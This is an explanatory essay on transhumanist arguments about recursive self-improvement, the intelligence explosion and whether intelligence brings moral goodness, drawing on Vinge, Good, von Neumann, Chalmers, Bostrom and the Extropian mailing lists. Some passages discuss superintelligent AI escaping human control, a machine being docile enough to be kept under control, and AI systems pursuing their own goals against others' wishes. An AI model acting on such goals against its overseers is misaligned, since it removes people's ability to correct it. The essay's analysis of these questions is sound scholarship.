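# Transhumanist arguments that minds can raise their own intelligence and moral quality

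## What transhumanists claimed, and who they were

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present human limits of body, intellect and character. The movement took its modern shape around 1990, and its first organisation developed in California among people who also hoped for much longer lives and settlements in space. Many of them thought that a mind clever enough to work on minds might improve itself or build something cleverer, and that the result could then do the same. Some expected the minds this process eventually produced to be morally better than humans as well.

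People often call this kind of self-improvement bootstrapping. The word evokes a man trying to lift himself off the ground by the loops on his own boots, which is impossible because the boots pull down on him as hard as he pulls up. Computer engineers use it for a process that does work, in which a tiny program loads a larger one, which in turn loads the operating system. The larger programs are already on the computer's disk, whereas a mind improving itself has no finished version to load. It has to work out the better version with its current abilities and judge the result by its current values.

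The argument contains three claims. The successor claim is that a mind can produce a more capable one, which may be a new machine, an enhanced person or an altered version of the original mind. The feedback claim is that each gain in ability helps produce the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The moral claim is that moral quality rises with intelligence.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose engineers build a machine that outthinks them, but only because a factory delivered a better chip. If the machine's extra ability doesn't help with making chips or designing minds, the successor claim has come true but the feedback claim hasn't. Even if the feedback ran for decades, through twenty generations of machines each designing the next, all twenty could want the same pointless or cruel thing the original wanted and pursue it with growing skill. The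 moral claim therefore needs its own evidence.

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing minds, and to reach goals in many different situations. The definition leaves out wisdom because including good judgment about ends would make the moral claim true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about any actual mind. Moral quality covers three things that can occur separately: knowing what is right, wanting to do it, and doing it. A landlord may know that his departing tenant deserves the deposit back, and be able to explain why, but keep it because he would rather have the money. If he became more intelligent, he might simply write a more convincing letter blaming the tenant for minor damage.

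### From Condorcet to the Principles of Extropy

The hope that knowledge and goodness advance together is much older than computers. In a book of 1795, the French Enlightenment philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet asked whether humanity might expect new discoveries to bring prosperity as an unavoidable consequence, along with progress "in the principles of conduct, and in moral practice". He also looked forward to a real improvement in people's moral, intellectual and physical faculties, which could come from better instruments for the faculties they have or from a change in their natural organisation. The philosopher Max More quotes the passage in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* as a forerunner of his own movement. He reads Condorcet as holding that growing knowledge would let people create a world of abundance, freedom and moral compassion, which is close to the transhumanist moral claim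 applied to a whole society.

In 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Bertrand Russell was more pessimistic in a 1924 essay. He saw kindliness as something science did not supply. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Russell thought that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another.

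More had moved to California from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. In 1988 he and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. Bell had coined the word "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. The Extropy Institute followed, with a mailing list that More dates to 1991 and conferences from 1994. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on the group. It described the group's odder customs, including new surnames, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!", and traced some of the group's ideas to the libertarian writers Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek.

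The group's creed was More's Principles of Extropy, which he first published in 1990 and kept rewriting. In the 2003 version, "perpetual progress" means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an open-ended lifespan, and an end to the political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on development. "Self-transformation" means pursuing ethical, intellectual and physical self-improvement through critical thinking, personal responsibility and experiment. The August 1992 text, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, already includes a commitment to "continual moral, intellectual, and physical self-improvement". It has "personal power" where later versions have "effectiveness", and its first principle is "boundless expansion". The five principles had become seven by September 1998, when More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked the mailing list to criticise a new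 draft.

More treats moral improvement as something a person has to affirm and work at, even though these lines put moral and intellectual growth side by side in one phrase. That separate commitment would be unnecessary if he expected intelligence to produce moral improvement. He also insists that transhumanists believe progress is possible and desirable, without believing it is inevitable, and he pairs the optimism in his principles with a demand that people actively create the future they want.

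### Vinge's essay and the mailing lists

The feedback claim reached most transhumanists through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. A computer might "wake up"; a large network might wake up together with its users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

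Vinge argued by analogy that intelligence could run away. Animals adapt to most problems only as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals, and Vinge saw no reason it could not then create minds more intelligent than itself, in less time. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had made a similar argument about machines that design machines. Vinge used the name "Singularity" for the point at which the old models of human affairs stop working.

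Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would differ in kind. He doubted that the weak form captured the important case, and suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand dog-years would produce no human insight. He also described how the runaway might never start. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off before anyone could automate the design work.

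Vinge did not promise that the Singularity would turn out well. He listed human extinction as a possible outcome and suspected that it might not be the scariest. He thought commercial and military competition would make the Singularity impossible to prevent, and that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than its unrestrained rivals. His most hopeful remark about machine character was that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one descended from beings with fangs and talons. That hope depends on the mind's origin rather than its intelligence. He also doubted that the classical concepts of good and evil would still apply. He thought they presuppose separate, unchanging minds connected only by narrow channels such as speech, whereas the new minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves. He expected some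 notions of ethics to survive, though he could see only glimmerings of them.

Much of the argument over such ideas took place on the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom names Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. He says the quality of the postings varied a good deal, but judges the best of them far ahead, in some respects, of anything in print. In 1998 Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vinge's concept of the singularity properly. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. He received thirteen replies, then opened a two-week debate on the list that September.

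The replies published as *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) show little agreement even about the feedback claim. Hanson doubted that smarter engineers would bring ever faster progress, and More expected a "Surge" in which large gains in intelligence might take decades or centuries. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge reduced his position to two points, neither of them about morality: superhuman intelligence looked achievable within some years if technical progress continued, and the progress it brought would be harder to understand than anything before.

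### Disagreement about goodness

Contributors to the same symposium contradicted each other on the moral claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then the list's most fervent advocate of the Singularity, wrote that superintelligent beings would be better at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be moved by it and better equipped to bring it about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and adopt some worthy goal. He wrote that any such tendency would be at most a law of human psychology, and he was unsure it was even that. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. He expected a superintelligence to have its makers' values if they avoided serious mistakes.

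Bostrom's park-bench example is an early version of what he later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. We can describe a clever being with a foolish purpose without contradiction, so the moral claim does not follow from the meaning of "intelligence". Clever beings might still tend to have better purposes in practice.

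Other contributors to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* held views between these two or outside that range. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that very intelligent beings might not want to run other people's lives, citing Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. That would make them harmless in one respect, but not necessarily good. The novelist David Brin thought that humanity needed to become saner and wiser quickly because weapons of mass destruction were spreading. He believed that Western civilisation had never been wiser, but he tied its best achievements, including justice and science, to open information and to people holding one another accountable. On his account, a society could become wiser without any change to its members' brains.

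The quarrel was still going two years later, in September 2000, when a member of the Extropians list signing as Zero Powers asked why an artificial intelligence would want to be friendly to humans at all. In its place, he wrote, he would probably find their problems puny. Michael Lorrey expected such a mind to grasp quickly that it owed its existence to its makers and still needed their help. By then Yudkowsky himself rejected the inference. In one reply to Lorrey (2000), he wrote that evolution had shaped the makers' behaviour, and that nobody could conclude from this that the machine would share it. The same day he told Zero Powers that people cannot infer what a superintelligence would do from their own feelings about goals. A correspondent with the address name xgl suggested that such a mind would act only because an act was objectively right. Christian Weisgerber objected that this assumed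 there was an objective ethics, and xgl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, accepted the correction and revised the statement.

Transhumanists also did not share a moral theory that could have settled the matter. Max More reports that they disagree far more about the basis of ethics than about metaphysics or knowledge. He says many Extropians thought in terms of virtues, while others became utilitarians of some kind. The claim that intelligence improves moral quality means something different to each group.

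Bostrom gave the clearest disavowal in *Transhumanist Values* (2003): "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism." He added that people could misuse the new technologies to cause enormous harm, up to the extinction of intelligent life. He made global security the project's one non-negotiable condition, and cited the eugenics movement as a warning against central plans for better people. His table of values lists "getting smarter" and care for the well-being of all sentient creatures as separate entries. He also wanted people to immediately start encouraging moral sentiments broad enough to include minds unlike their own, in case humanity one day branched into several kinds of being. This suggests he did not expect higher intelligence to bring those sentiments by itself. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished knowing from wanting more sharply.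 He argued that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to decide what it wanted in the first place.

### From the mailing lists to work on AI risk

Anyone who accepts that last point has a practical problem, and several people from the lists made careers of working on it. In February 2000, discussion of superintelligent AI and risks to human survival began on a new mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"). On 27 July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an early announcement by Yudkowsky, listed the institute's subjects as AI that could understand and modify itself, the Singularity, and "Friendly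 AI", meaning goal systems designed for benevolence. The institute's long-term purpose was still to bring about the Singularity.

In Friendly AI, benevolence is something engineers have to build. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky set out the design features he thought a benevolent mind would require and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. Members of SL4 then questioned the details. In a 2002 message, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, one member defended a version of friendliness based on what people themselves want, arguing that it was the best model of morality Yudkowsky had come up with so far.

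Later research followed fairly directly from this. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the field was closely tied to transhumanism between 2000 and 2012, with the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders, and the Singularity Institute's mission moved over those years from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky's essays on the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong drew many readers to the subject, and the institute held annual Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and by June 2022 it had received almost $15 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, by the EA Forum's count. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to free the movement from its reputation for cultishness. Bostrom took an academic route,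 and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made risks to human survival a university subject.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had both answered Vinge ten years before they took up the old arguments again in late 2008. This time they debated online how far a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities. The collected debate, including later exchanges and essays that the editors added, runs to more than 700 pages.

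## Whether a mind can make a more capable mind

Many people feel that a maker cannot make something more sophisticated than itself. A spoon factory, for example, is much more complicated than a spoon. If this were true of minds, no mind could design a more capable successor. Any machine that people designed would have only a fraction of their ability, and anything that machine designed would have a smaller fraction still.

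The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel provided early evidence against the intuition that a mind cannot make something more capable than itself. He wrote a program that learned to play checkers at the level of a good county player, far above his own. Samuel supplied the learning method, and the program used it to acquire its skill. But the program could only play checkers. It could not write another program, let alone a better one, so it left open whether a mind can make something that is better than itself at making minds.

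### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures on the general problem at the University of Illinois. Arthur Burks edited them into a book after von Neumann's death. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines would reproduce without outside control and might become more complex as they did so.

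Von Neumann began from a contradiction. Living things reproduce themselves, and over the course of evolution simple organisms have given rise to much more elaborate ones. But machine tools make it seem that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. A lathe is more complicated than the parts it turns, and an automaton that builds another apparently has to contain a complete description of its product as well as rules for assembling it. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's purposeful operations are, which has more to do with what the object can do than with how intricate it looks.

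He designed a machine on paper to see which impression was right. It floats in a container among a practically unlimited supply of spare parts of about a dozen kinds, including switches that process signals, rigid girders, muscles that contract, and organs that weld parts together or cut them apart. He had to choose the parts carefully. If each were as complex as a whole organism, their definitions would already contain what he was trying to explain, and if each were a single atom, the problem would become one about the structure of matter.

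The machine consists of three automata and a description. The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine that these parts can make, and builds that machine. The copier, B, turns one description into two. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off. The description is a chain of girders on which a side piece stands for 1 and the absence of one for 0. If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, the process runs as follows:

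1. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(X).
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one of the copies.
3. C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The product is X together with φ(X). The design of A, B and C doesn't depend on which machine X is, so X can be the combination A + B + C. Given its own description, this combined machine builds another of the same kind with a description attached. If B makes one more copy of the description, the parent keeps one too and can reproduce again.

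This arrangement avoids an infinite regress because the plan describes only the three automata. A machine that contained a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of that plan, and so on without end. Here, A carries out the plan, and B copies it without interpreting it. Von Neumann preferred this to a machine that examines itself, because the parts of a finished machine connect in every direction and are hard to go through one by one. He later suggested that self-examination would probably also lead to logical paradoxes.

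So far the child only equals its parent. To get a more complicated child, von Neumann extended the description to cover a further device, D, which can be anything the parts allow:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The parent has no device D, but the child has one, along with the description it needs to pass D on. Von Neumann wanted his machines to do useful work as well as replicate, and *From Idea to Reality* notes that this work could grow more complex as the machines evolved. Random changes could act as mutations. An error in the description of A, B or C will probably make the child sterile, but a child with an error in the description of D reproduces normally and passes on the altered device. Von Neumann thought that most such accidents would end the line, as they do in nature, but that some lines would survive.

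He concluded that machines below a certain minimum size make machines simpler than themselves, but that above this size synthesis can become "explosive", with every machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Alan Turing's work on computation suggested why such a threshold should exist. Turing had shown that a machine past a certain finite level of complexity can imitate any other machine, even a much more complicated one, if it has the right instructions. A constructor that can follow any description is general in the same way, so a more complicated product needs a longer description but no change to the constructor.

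Von Neumann guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate. He also said that nobody yet knew how to define or measure complication. The threshold is therefore a well-motivated conjecture, unlike the self-reproducing design, which anyone can check step by step.

The difficulty for the successor claim is explaining where D comes from. The formula above assumes that somebody has already written D's description, so if D is a pump, the writer knew how pumps work. Von Neumann removed an objection to *building* something more complicated than the builder, but he did not make it any easier to *design*. Mutation and selection might take the place of a designer. Von Neumann thought that collisions between his machines could set off something like natural selection, but he made only a few remarks on the subject and said the conditions deserved study. Nothing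 in the scheme favours minds over pumps either, so a line of machines could gain parts for a million generations without gaining any intelligence.

### Good's argument about designers

I. J. Good went straight to the problem of design. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument, in numbered steps, is this:

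1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore be far better than people at designing machines.
4. So it can design machines better still, and there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), quotes the passage but stops just before those words. The omitted words make the machine's cooperation a separate condition, which its intelligence does not guarantee. Good, half joking, valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world, which someone had estimated at £100 billion. He added that he was unsure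 whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

Chalmers argues that a machine better than people at design can also design something better than itself, which does not follow immediately from its being better than people. Call the intelligence of the best machine humans could design *h*. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so its intelligence is at most *h*. Because it is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine with intelligence above *h*, and therefore above its own. For this to continue past one generation, each more intelligent machine must also be a better designer. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and it belongs to the feedback claim.

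Even the single generation depends on how much Good included in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A machine can far surpass people at designing minds only if much better minds are possible. If the best mind people could make were also the best possible, nothing could outdo them at making minds, and an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense could not exist. So anyone who grants that people will build one has already granted that minds far above the human level are possible.

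Good gave little support for that premise. He called his paper speculative and promised no blueprint. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, so teaching it would resemble teaching a child. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no reason for that figure.

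*The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries on his paper, describes a parody that challenges the same point, by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. A superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would expect the explosion. Chalmers points out that we may not know how to teach a superteacher, and that the capacity of pupils' brains may limit what better teaching can do. He thinks an advocate can argue that designing machines differs from teaching in these respects. That argument would need evidence about machines and minds that Good's reasoning does not contain.

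### Evolution as evidence

The best-known evidence is human evolution. Natural selection has no intelligence or foresight, yet it produced human minds, so a maker doesn't need to have a quality to give it to what it makes. Chalmers argues that if such a process could produce human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too, and much faster, because they can plan.

Evolution produced intelligence, but it is less certain that people can do the same. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of organisms to work with. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that artificial evolution may need more complexity than people can supply in any reasonable time. Chalmers replied that engineers need not repeat the history of life, since any process that ends in an intelligent system would do. He had no conclusive argument that a shorter route exists,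 but would be surprised if none were within reach over the next few centuries.

Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom found a less obvious weakness. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. Even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, the inhabitants of such a planet would find that it had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on every second planet. We can therefore infer from our existence that mindless processes can make minds, but little about how hard it is.

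The evolutionary argument can still be partly defended. Octopuses became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of the evolutionary tree, which did not have to happen for human observers to exist. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the "self-indication assumption", on which the fact that one exists favours theories with more observers, including the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers has some sympathy with this but concedes that the matter is not clear-cut. In his reply, he gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rests most of the case on copying the brain.

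### Chalmers's three premises

The copying argument belongs to a larger structure, which Chalmers drew up so that anyone who rejects the intelligence explosion would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not require machines to be conscious. The premises are:

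1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", and together they imply that AI++ will arrive within a few centuries. Whether minds at our level can make something more capable depends on the steps to AI and then to AI+. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends mostly on the proportionality thesis.

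Chalmers's main argument that AI can be built is that the brain is a machine, that people will learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. A few critics deny that the brain is the right sort of machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that it uses quantum processes no ordinary computer can simulate. Chalmers answers that engineers could then use the same processes, since his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. He considers it a more serious objection that a non-physical mind might direct the brain. He thinks the evidence is against this view but does not regard the question as settled.

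Several commentators said the simulation would leave out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield said this was understanding, while the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasized the body and its surroundings, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasized culture. Chalmers replied that builders can include whatever turns out to matter, by giving the machine a robot body or by simulating an environment and a society around it. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own psychology before they could design a mind greater than theirs. But someone can copy a mechanism without understanding it, and a learning system may become intelligent in a different way. Samuel's program is a small example, since it learned to play checkers in a way its author could not.

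Chalmers gets from AI to AI+ with the idea of an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Computer programs are usually extendible. For example, someone with a working learning algorithm can refine it, run it for longer or give it more data. Ordinary human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Genetic techniques such as embryo selection might change that.

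By this test, copying a brain is not obviously extendible either. A rough copy improves as the copying gets better, but even a perfect copy of Bowden's brain is only as clever as Bowden. Simulating a brain is Chalmers's favoured reason for expecting human-level AI, yet it may not lead beyond that level. Machine learning and artificial evolution could, but Chalmers supports them partly with the evolutionary argument, to which he later gave less weight. He supposes that brain copies would help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run the copies on faster hardware and in large groups, experiment on their structure and learn from them how thinking works. That seems reasonable, though the step from AI to AI+ then depends on the results of research that the copies have yet to do.

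A critic could also say that no higher intelligence is possible, or that minds like ours cannot reach it. Any small change to the human mind might make it less intelligent. Chalmers replies that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. He adds that designers can also make large changes, going straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one. These replies make a limit near human intelligence unlikely but do not rule it out.

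Selmer Bringsjord, one of the philosophers who commented, argued for such a ceiling from the theory of computation. Ordinary Turing machines cannot, by computing alone, create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so he concluded that they can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that one machine can be more intelligent than another in the same computational class. If human brains are Turing machines, then so are the brains of mice and apes, and the whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein lies within one class. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence for that class.

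Jesse Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that the argument proves "both too much and too little". If it were sound, he says, we should infer that the singularity has already happened and that we are doomed. On Chalmers's reconstruction, superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we are probably living in one, and its owners would probably shut it down before we grew clever enough to threaten them. Chalmers doubts that they would shut it down. He thinks most simulations would probably run unobserved, like a program a scientist leaves running overnight to collect the statistics in the morning, and an unobserved world poses little danger to anyone outside it. Even if Prinz were right about the danger, his objection would not count against the successor claim, because his simulators are themselves superintelligent and destroying us would only stop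 us from using a capacity we had.

Robin Hanson had almost the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and cultures keep developing, so he expected arbitrarily large increases in intelligence even without AI. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

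### What could stop a mind that is able to do it

Chalmers uses *defeater* for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motivation. People might lose interest in building AI+, or governments might forbid it. An AI+ might also decline to make a successor, because its designers made it reluctant or because it worked out that a successor would be against its interests. Good had read a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could keep its job and improve itself beyond recognition by adding new equipment.

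Chalmers thinks that motives are most likely to stop the process, but doubts that a ban would last forever. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. He also argues that if the first AI+ greatly valued making better ones, it would continue whatever others wanted, but that earlier systems might hold back such an AI+ if it came later.

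The qualification about defeaters makes the argument easier to defend but weakens its conclusion, which now concerns what minds *could* make and gives little indication of what they will make. Chalmers also admits in a note that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurred. Suppose a design for AI+ exists but needs more electricity than the world generates. One person could call the shortage a defeater. Another could say that nobody has the capacity to build the machine, in which case the shortage counts against the successor claim itself.

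### If intelligence is not one quantity

All these definitions depend on our being able to rank minds from less to more intelligent. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*, although the statistician Cosma Shalizi regards it as a statistical artefact. Whatever explains the pattern in humans, machines need not share it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman performance in others, and even within one field to mix striking insight with mistakes that few people would make. On this account, any single number for general intelligence is arbitrary.

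If one machine is better at proving theorems and another is better at noticing when a supplier is lying, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each skill, and there may be no correct weighting. The same is true of a machine and its maker. "More intelligent than the most intelligent human" has a clear meaning if the machine is better at everything, but may have no clear meaning otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that any measure people devised would be so centred on humans that it would distort what it was meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least record something humans care about. That is fair, but it does not show that the things we care about increase and decrease together.

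Chalmers had a better answer in his original paper, where he restated the argument without the word "intelligence". Choose some definite capacity that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability, and let G(x) be the amount of it that a system x has. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. For that capacity, the successor claim is then simply:

G′(x) > G(x)

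This version can be true of one capacity and false of another. To reach further conclusions, Chalmers has to assume that some other capacity we care about, H, also rises when G rises far enough. He thinks skill at calculation may well rise with intelligence, but that wisdom is less likely to. He doubts that better designers would be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they could create happy systems if they chose to.

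Samuel satisfied the inequality for skill at checkers. A machine satisfies it for von Neumann's complication when it has the description of a larger machine, at least if complication is measured by the number of parts. Evolution made minds without having one, so it proves that minds can arise from something less capable, though nobody knows how much time and luck that took. Good's argument requires the inequality to hold for the ability to design minds, starting with humans, and none of these cases establishes that. The AI researcher Drew McDermott saw little reason to think that AI++ is possible at all, and Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument that it is. Chalmers argued instead, and McDermott partly agreed, that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed to build a civilisation were also close to the maximum possible.

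## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that a smarter being is better at inventing even smarter beings, so "everything goes to infinity". Robin Hanson answered that this depends on how quickly the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. If it grows fast enough, each step will take longer than the last, even for smarter beings. Hanson thought people knew far too little to rule that out.

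Yudkowsky (1996) replied with a sum. Computing power was doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose the researchers who design computers are themselves programs, as able as humans, running on the computers they design. Once the hardware is twice as fast they think twice as fast, and two years of their work fits into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

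2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

By this calculation, computing power becomes infinite four years after programs reach human ability, even though the researchers in it get faster but not smarter. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process could outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty scaled.

That conclusion is too strong. The sum assumes that the programs speed up in exact proportion to the hardware, and that neither has a physical limit. It also treats the whole interval between two generations of chips as thinking time, leaving no time for manufacturing or testing. Finally, it assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of thought, which Hanson had questioned.

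We can add Hanson's doubt to the sum by assuming that each doubling takes *r* times as much thought as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years instead of 4. If *r* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. If *r* is 3, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Yudkowsky's programs therefore double their speed in less and less time only if each doubling takes less than twice as much thought as the one before.

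A few weeks later, a list member called Twirlip objected that the curve might level off. Yudkowsky answered with a different mechanism, in which the complicated ideas of one generation of minds become the simple building blocks of the next. After one such step, a mind would take in all human knowledge at a glance, as people take in a picture. He left open whether it could then invent new kinds of thought, and admitted he had thought of the idea in perhaps thirty seconds.

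### Proportional gains and the growth equation

Chalmers added the proportionality thesis to Good's argument. According to this thesis, a mind's ability to design intelligent systems always grows in proportion to its intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes a later wording in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the twenty-fifth generation will be about eleven times as intelligent as the original.

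The thesis counts generations and leaves out how long each one takes. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential. If each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's sum. If each takes twice as long, the thesis can be perfectly true while progress slows almost to a halt. A simple equation brings time back in:

dI/dt = c · I^k

Here I is the intelligence of whatever is doing the research, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent k determines how strongly the present level of intelligence affects the rate. With I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1, three values of k give these results:

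| | t = 10 | t = 15 | t = 19 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| k = 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| k = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

If t is in years, the first doubling takes 8.3 years when k is 0.5 and the second takes 11.7. When k is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. When k is 1.5, the first three take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and the times keep shrinking until intelligence becomes infinite at t = 20. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so something the equation leaves out must slow the growth before then.

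All three cases involve feedback. Even when k is 0.5, intelligence is rising twice as fast at t = 20 as at the start. Each gain speeds up the next in absolute terms whenever k is above 0, but each doubling takes less time than the last only when k is above 1. People can therefore agree that AI helps to build better AI and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

In research, k combines two effects. Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. If effort grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, then k = a − b. For example, if a mind twice as intelligent does twice as much useful research but finds the next unit of intelligence twice as hard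 to gain, k is 0 and intelligence rises at a constant rate.

The value of k is hard to determine because it can change over time, perhaps starting high while the easy discoveries last and falling later. It also depends on how we measure intelligence. If we replace every score with its logarithm, the same machines that showed exponential growth now show linear growth.

### What history can say about the exponent

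Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in 2008 and looked to history for evidence, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began with tools that help people improve other tools, which may in turn help improve the first ones. When this loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly, but these bursts usually run out. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

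Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to push a set of tools through a burst of this kind and keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

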